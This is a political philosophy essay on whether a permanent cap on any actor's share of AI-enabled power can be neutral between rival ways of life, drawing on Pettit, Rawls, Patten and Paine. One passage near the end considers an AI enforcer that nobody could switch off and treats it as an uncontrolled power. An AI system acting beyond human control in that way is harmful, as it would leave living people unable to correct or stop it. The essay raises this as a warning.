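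Hardly any law is neutral in its effects. Lovett and Whitfield quote Will Kymlicka's explanation in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) that when people are free to speak and associate, they compare ways of life, and the less attractive ones lose members. Lovett and Whitfield add the example of a law that requires humane slaughter. It may be meant only to protect animals, but it could make kosher food more expensive and so make it harder to live as an observant Jew.

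Equal effects are an especially strange goal here because the Gathering and the pluralists can't both succeed. If there were 99 movements that each wanted sole authority, and one group of pluralists, giving them all the same chance of success would mean giving each at most 1 per cent. The state would in effect have to hold a lottery for the whole future, with a 99 per cent chance that one of the 99 movements ended up ruling everybody. Having no cap wouldn't be neutral in effect either, because it would favour whichever movement was best at acquiring power.

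Patten rejects neutrality of effect for this kind of reason, but he thinks judging policies by lawmakers' intentions permits too many of them. A government might establish the majority's church only because this would make people more willing to obey the law. Its aim would be neutral, but it would still favour one church. Patten proposes neutrality of *treatment*, which requires a state's policies to be equally accommodating to rival conceptions of the good. If a council opens a field to every team sport on the same terms, it treats softball and cricket equally, even if the town has too few cricketers for a game.

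A cap seems to pass this test because it sets the same ceiling for everyone, but a rule that applies to everyone can still burden some groups more than others. For example, a member of the Gathering could propose a different rule for the field, that no team may use more than half of it. This would prevent a proper game of cricket, which needs the whole field, but still allow five-a-side football.

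Patten would probably say that the state owes the Gathering no neutrality here. He bases neutrality on people's claim to a fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good, and he excludes conceptions that are hostile to other people's opportunity to do so. Someone who demanded neutral treatment for such a conception would contradict himself, because he would be asking the state to respect his opportunity by denying it to others. A believer could avoid the contradiction by demanding power on the grounds that his religion is true, but then he would no longer be asking for neutrality.

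This answer works against a movement that would rule unbelievers by force, but not against people who want a single democratic world state in which everyone has an equal vote. They aren't hostile to anyone's self-determination, yet a cap of a tenth of the world's AI-enabled power would prevent their state from holding most of it. Supporters of a cap therefore need to give them a reason beyond the claim that a divided world is better.

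### Reasons that everyone could share

A state breaches neutrality of justification if its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Charles Larmore defends this kind of neutrality by arguing that respecting people as rational agents means imposing only principles that we can justify to them as well as to ourselves.

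Principles that treat every way of life alike may still have a partisan justification. According to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, Larmore sees this problem in John Stuart Mill. Mill's rules about when society may interfere with people are neutral between ways of life, but he defended them by praising individuality, which many reasonable people value less than he did. A cap could have the same problem if its supporters defended it by praising independence or variety.

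Rawls tried to solve the problem by limiting the reasons that citizens give one another for basic laws. *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason* (Freeman, 2020) describes these "public reasons" as resting on interests that people share as free and equal citizens, whatever their religion. The idea goes back to John Locke, who thought that governments should look after people's lives, liberty, health and possessions, but not their souls.

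Supporters of a cap could argue that a single authority nobody could stop would be able to take anyone's life, liberty or possessions. The Gathering's members also have an interest in keeping these things, and the argument includes no claim about what God wants.

Perfectionists, who think a state may promote good ways of life, doubt that respect requires so much restraint. They say a state can respect people it thinks mistaken by giving them sound reasons and leaving them able to change their minds. Martha Nussbaum replies that people's deepest beliefs are so much a part of them that when a government publicly disparages those beliefs, it treats the believers as less than equal. Both sides could accept a law that barred anyone from holding this much power, but Nussbaum would have good reason to object if the law also declared the Gathering's faith false.

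### Is non-domination good for everyone?

Pettit thinks his ideal of freedom can provide reasons of the right kind. In *Republicanism* he argues that non-domination is a primary good, Rawls's term for something that people have reason to want whatever else they want. People who live at another's mercy never know when he will interfere, have to keep watching and placating him, and rank below him. Such dependence would disrupt a monk's plans as much as a banker's. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, notes that this is why Pettit thinks a republican state can be relatively neutral.

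The argument applies to the Gathering while it is weak, because its members would be in danger if some other movement took over. It is less convincing once they expect to win. Suppose that a utilitarian movement values the future in proportion to the share of resources it controls. Under a cap it would control a share *a*. Without one, it has a chance *p* of controlling everything and would otherwise control nothing. If a rival's victory would be no worse for it than an empty universe, it does better without the cap whenever

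*p* > *a*.

A movement with a 2 per cent share and a 5 per cent chance of total victory should therefore oppose the cap. But if a victorious rival would do harm worth −*L*, the movement does better without the cap only if

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *a*.

With *L* at 0.1, the left side is about −0.045, and the same movement should support the cap. The Gathering's members might be more inclined to gamble than the utilitarians, because they may see a world only partly under God's authority as hardly better than one not under it at all.

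Pettit therefore gives everyone a reason to want non-domination for themselves. But to show that everyone has most reason to support a rule that secures it for other people too, he also needs a moral premise about how people should treat one another.

Pettit's point that "arbitrary" is a descriptive word doesn't show that caps are neutral. He complains that critics who miss this point wrongly think his definition of freedom has values built into it. A court could find, without judging the Gathering's faith, that its authority would be unchecked. But whether a sausage contains pork is also a descriptive question, and a law against selling pork is not neutral between people who eat it and people who don't.

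Moen doubts that the description is free of values. On Pettit's account, people control a government's interference if they force it to serve their common interests. These are interests they could admit to in public without embarrassment, because pursuing them is compatible with treating others as free and equal. The Gathering's interest in ruling everybody would not count because it would fail this moral test.

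Values also affect which choices count as basic liberties, since Pettit selects the choices that matter for flourishing in a particular society. If nearly everyone in a country belonged to the Gathering, they might think the freedom to obey the true authority very important and the freedom to change religion not at all important. A worldwide cap would have to protect people in that country and in countries with quite different lists of basic liberties.

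Pettit's best defence is his requirement that a basic liberty be one that everyone can exercise at the same time. People can all worship at once, but they can't all rule the world. The requirement excludes the Gathering's project without implying that it is worthless, and it would equally exclude a pluralist's attempt to rule. But it assumes that people should have equal liberties, which the Gathering may deny.

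### People who prefer to obey

Some people want to live under a superior. Moen reports an objection from Lovett and Whitfield that certain women hold ideals they can live by only if they are subject to a husband who answers to nobody. Suppose Ingrid believes that a wife should obey her husband in everything. On Pettit's view, she is as unfree as the prisoner who learns to like prison, but her being unfree doesn't show that freedom would be good for her.

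Republican law would let Ingrid obey her husband every day, as a nun obeys her superior, but it would also let her stop. Many religious people would lose nothing by this, because they think obedience is worth more when it is given freely. But Ingrid would lose something if she thinks a husband's authority should be impossible to revoke. Likewise, under a cap, the Gathering's members could still follow their leaders in everything, but they could not make it impossible for anyone to leave.

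Some critics think that republicans have a more general bias towards independent people. Thomas Nagel objected similarly that Rawls's early work assumed that the best anyone can wish for is to pursue their own path without obstruction. Some republicans and communitarians have themselves accused liberals of favouring individualists and ignoring the social side of a good life. Kymlicka thinks that they misunderstood liberalism, though he grants that they raised important questions about how the state relates to society and culture.

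Lovett and Whitfield accept a mild version of the objection that republicanism isn't neutral between ways of life. Republicans usually say that domination matters because people can't flourish under it, which is already a view about what is good for human beings, though a thin one. Republicans therefore can't also argue that the state should stay out of such questions because reasonable people will always disagree about them. Lovett and Whitfield conclude that republicans must either give up their main argument for non-domination or admit that their view may be compatible with promoting some ways of life over others.

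Moen thinks the bias depends on how much republicans ask of citizens. Pettit asks for what he calls virtual control, which lets people get on with their lives as long as they speak up when "the red lights go on". This suits almost any way of life, but Moen argues that it requires only the institutions that Carter and Kramer would already recommend for keeping as many combinations of options open as possible. For stronger protection, citizens would have to look for abuses of power, and the state would have to make them want to, perhaps through compulsory civic education. Benjamin Rush, a leader of the American Revolution, hoped to turn men into "republican machines". A contemplative monk, or anyone else who found politics a distraction, would do badly in such a society.

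A cap is more neutral than safeguards that depend on civic virtue, because specialists can count chips and inspect data centres while a monk stays in his monastery. But a cap doesn't stop ten powers from forming a coalition or oppressing their own people, and citizens might have to stay ready to organise against either. The more their freedom depends on this readiness, the more the arrangement favours people who enjoy public life.

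Even people who agree that independence is good may rank it below salvation, peace or prosperity. According to a liberal criticism in *Response to Eric MacGilvray's Review of The Well-Ordered Republic*, the new claim in Pettit's republicanism was that non-domination should take strict priority over other political values. If a cap depends on that priority, showing that everyone has *some* reason to want non-domination isn't enough to justify it.

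### Welfare and political equality

The welfare argument is no more neutral, because it has to say what makes a life go well. Some philosophers think it is happiness, some think it is getting what one wants, and others include things like knowledge and friendship, whether or not one wants them. For the Gathering, the best life is one of communion with God, and a world that lets people turn away from God may harm them forever. Freeman says few if any religions accept the utilitarian view that overall happiness is the ultimate good.

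Whether a cap is justified on welfare grounds can depend on the theory of welfare. Suppose nine people in ten want a single authority. If welfare is getting what one wants, a cap frustrates most people's wishes, and a welfarist has to count that against it. If welfare is happiness, frustrating those wishes matters only as far as it makes people unhappy.

A welfarist could try to avoid the dispute by counting only harms that almost every theory recognises, such as torture, famine and early death. This approach, which is close to Locke's, gives people of nearly any outlook a reason to fear a cruel or incompetent ruler, but no reason to object to an authority that would certainly keep everyone healthy, well fed and devout. The welfarist can't say whether people would be better off under that authority than in a freer and less devout world without taking a side on what is good for them.

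The argument against oligarchy assumes political equality, meaning that everyone in a community is entitled to a real share in ruling it. The Gathering might reply that authority comes from God, and that people have no more right to vote on it than on the laws of physics. But religious people don't have to think this. Locke believed that people are free and equal *because* God created them that way. So the argument conflicts with theocracy, but not with religion as such.

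The anti-oligarchy argument also takes no position on whether an obedient life is worse than an independent one. Ingrid could accept it and go on obeying her husband, as long as she kept her vote. The argument therefore seems less partisan about how people should live than Pettit's does, though it is openly partisan about how they should govern themselves.

Rawls hoped that citizens of a democracy could treat equality as common ground, because it is already part of their political culture. In his review of *Political Liberalism*, where Rawls developed this idea, Michael Sandel tests it against the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted the national government to take no position on whether slavery was wrong, since Americans disagreed about it. Sandel asks how a liberal who sets aside controversial moral views can reject Douglas's position and oppose slavery.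 Rawls can answer that slavery contradicts the idea of free and equal citizens, but many Americans in 1858 didn't think that idea applied to everyone.

A worldwide cap faces the same difficulty, because billions of people live under governments that don't practice political equality, and some of those governments reject it in principle. Supporters of a cap would have to argue that equality is right, since they can't assume everyone already believes in it.

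That need not make neutrality a sham. Patten compares it to the United States staying neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway for the sake of its friendship with Sweden, where the conduct is neutral even though the reason for it isn't. Likewise, a cap could leave people free to live in almost any way they chose and still rest on a belief in equality that the Gathering rejects. Its members could fairly complain if anyone told them that the cap rested on no moral view.

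### People who are not yet born

The Gathering could also object that the cap is permanent. "Permanent" could mean that the cap has no end date, like a law against murder, or that it is hard to repeal, like most constitutions. It could also mean that nobody may ever repeal it, in which case later generations would live under a rule they had no part in making and could not change.

Thomas Paine attacked such rules in *Rights of Man* (1791). Edmund Burke had cited an English Parliament's promise that the people and their descendants would obey William and Mary and their heirs for ever. Paine thought each generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it, and he condemned "the vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave". He accepted that old laws could stay in force indefinitely, because the living could repeal them and hadn't.

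Jefferson went further and argued that laws should lapse after 19 years. He estimated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any one time would be dead by then. He didn't think a power of repeal was enough, because factions and corrupt legislators could keep a law in force after most people had stopped wanting it. A law that lapsed by itself would put the burden on those who wanted to keep it.

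An unrepealable cap can dominate people even after its founders are dead and can't interfere with anyone, because somebody has to enforce it. If the enforcers must follow the founders' instructions whatever living people decide, then living people don't control them. If the founders gave the job to an AI system that nobody could switch off, that system would be the kind of uncontrolled power that republicans fear. It would probably also break the cap, because an enforcer that could overpower an actor at the cap would have to be above the cap itself. Several actors would have to enforce the cap together, and all of them would have to answer to living people.

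Jefferson's remedy is dangerous in this case because, if a cap lapsed every 19 years, an ambitious government could prepare for the date and take control before anyone voted on a renewal. James Madison raised a milder version of this worry in his reply to Jefferson, warning that a constitution with an end date could leave a gap with no government. He also pointed out that some burdens, such as debts from a war of independence, benefit the people who inherit them.

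Paine's own principle supports making repeal difficult. While a cap is in force, every generation can reconsider it. If one generation repeals it and the Gathering then gains power that nobody can take back, all later generations lose that choice. That generation would bind its descendants far more tightly than the founders had bound it. Mill argued similarly that the principle of freedom can't require someone to be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would give up all his later freedom.

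Some constitutions already protect later choices in this way. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, though it ceases to apply once the German people freely adopt a new one. Rawls thought the American Supreme Court could reject an amendment that repealed the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and religion. Critics have asked whether that view rests on anything more than tradition.

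People can also entrench terrible rules. In March 1861 the United States Congress approved an amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the country abolished slavery in 1865. If its supporters had been able to use AI systems to enforce it for ever, slavery might never have ended. They too believed they were protecting something valuable, so today's supporters of a cap can't treat their own sincerity as proof that the cap should be entrenched.

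Liberal democracy may not be the best system people will ever devise. The usual case for it is that everything else people have tried has been worse. Later generations might learn to build institutions fairer and wiser than elections, perhaps with the help of AI systems they understand much better than anyone understands today's. A liberal constitution that nobody could amend would stop them from adopting those institutions.

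A cap prescribes much less than a constitution does. It doesn't require elections, private property or freedom of religion, and ten theocracies could all comply with it. This makes it more neutral and less likely to block an improvement. It would block only improvements that need one very powerful authority, such as the democratic world state. If people later found a reliable way to keep that state under everyone's control, the cap would block something good.

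A slow procedure for repeal could address both dangers. Suppose that each generation has a 5 per cent chance of voting for repeal by mistake, in a panic or under the influence of a passing movement. If one vote is enough, the chance of a mistaken repeal within 20 generations is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

If two successive generations must both vote for repeal, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a mistaken repeal falls to about 4 per cent. In practice it would be higher, because parents pass on their mistakes, and a movement that won the first vote might control the schools before the second. A good reason for repeal should usually still hold a generation later, though people who needed a world state urgently might not be able to wait that long. The Gathering could campaign against the cap under this rule like anyone else, but it would also have to persuade people who had grown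 up since the first vote.
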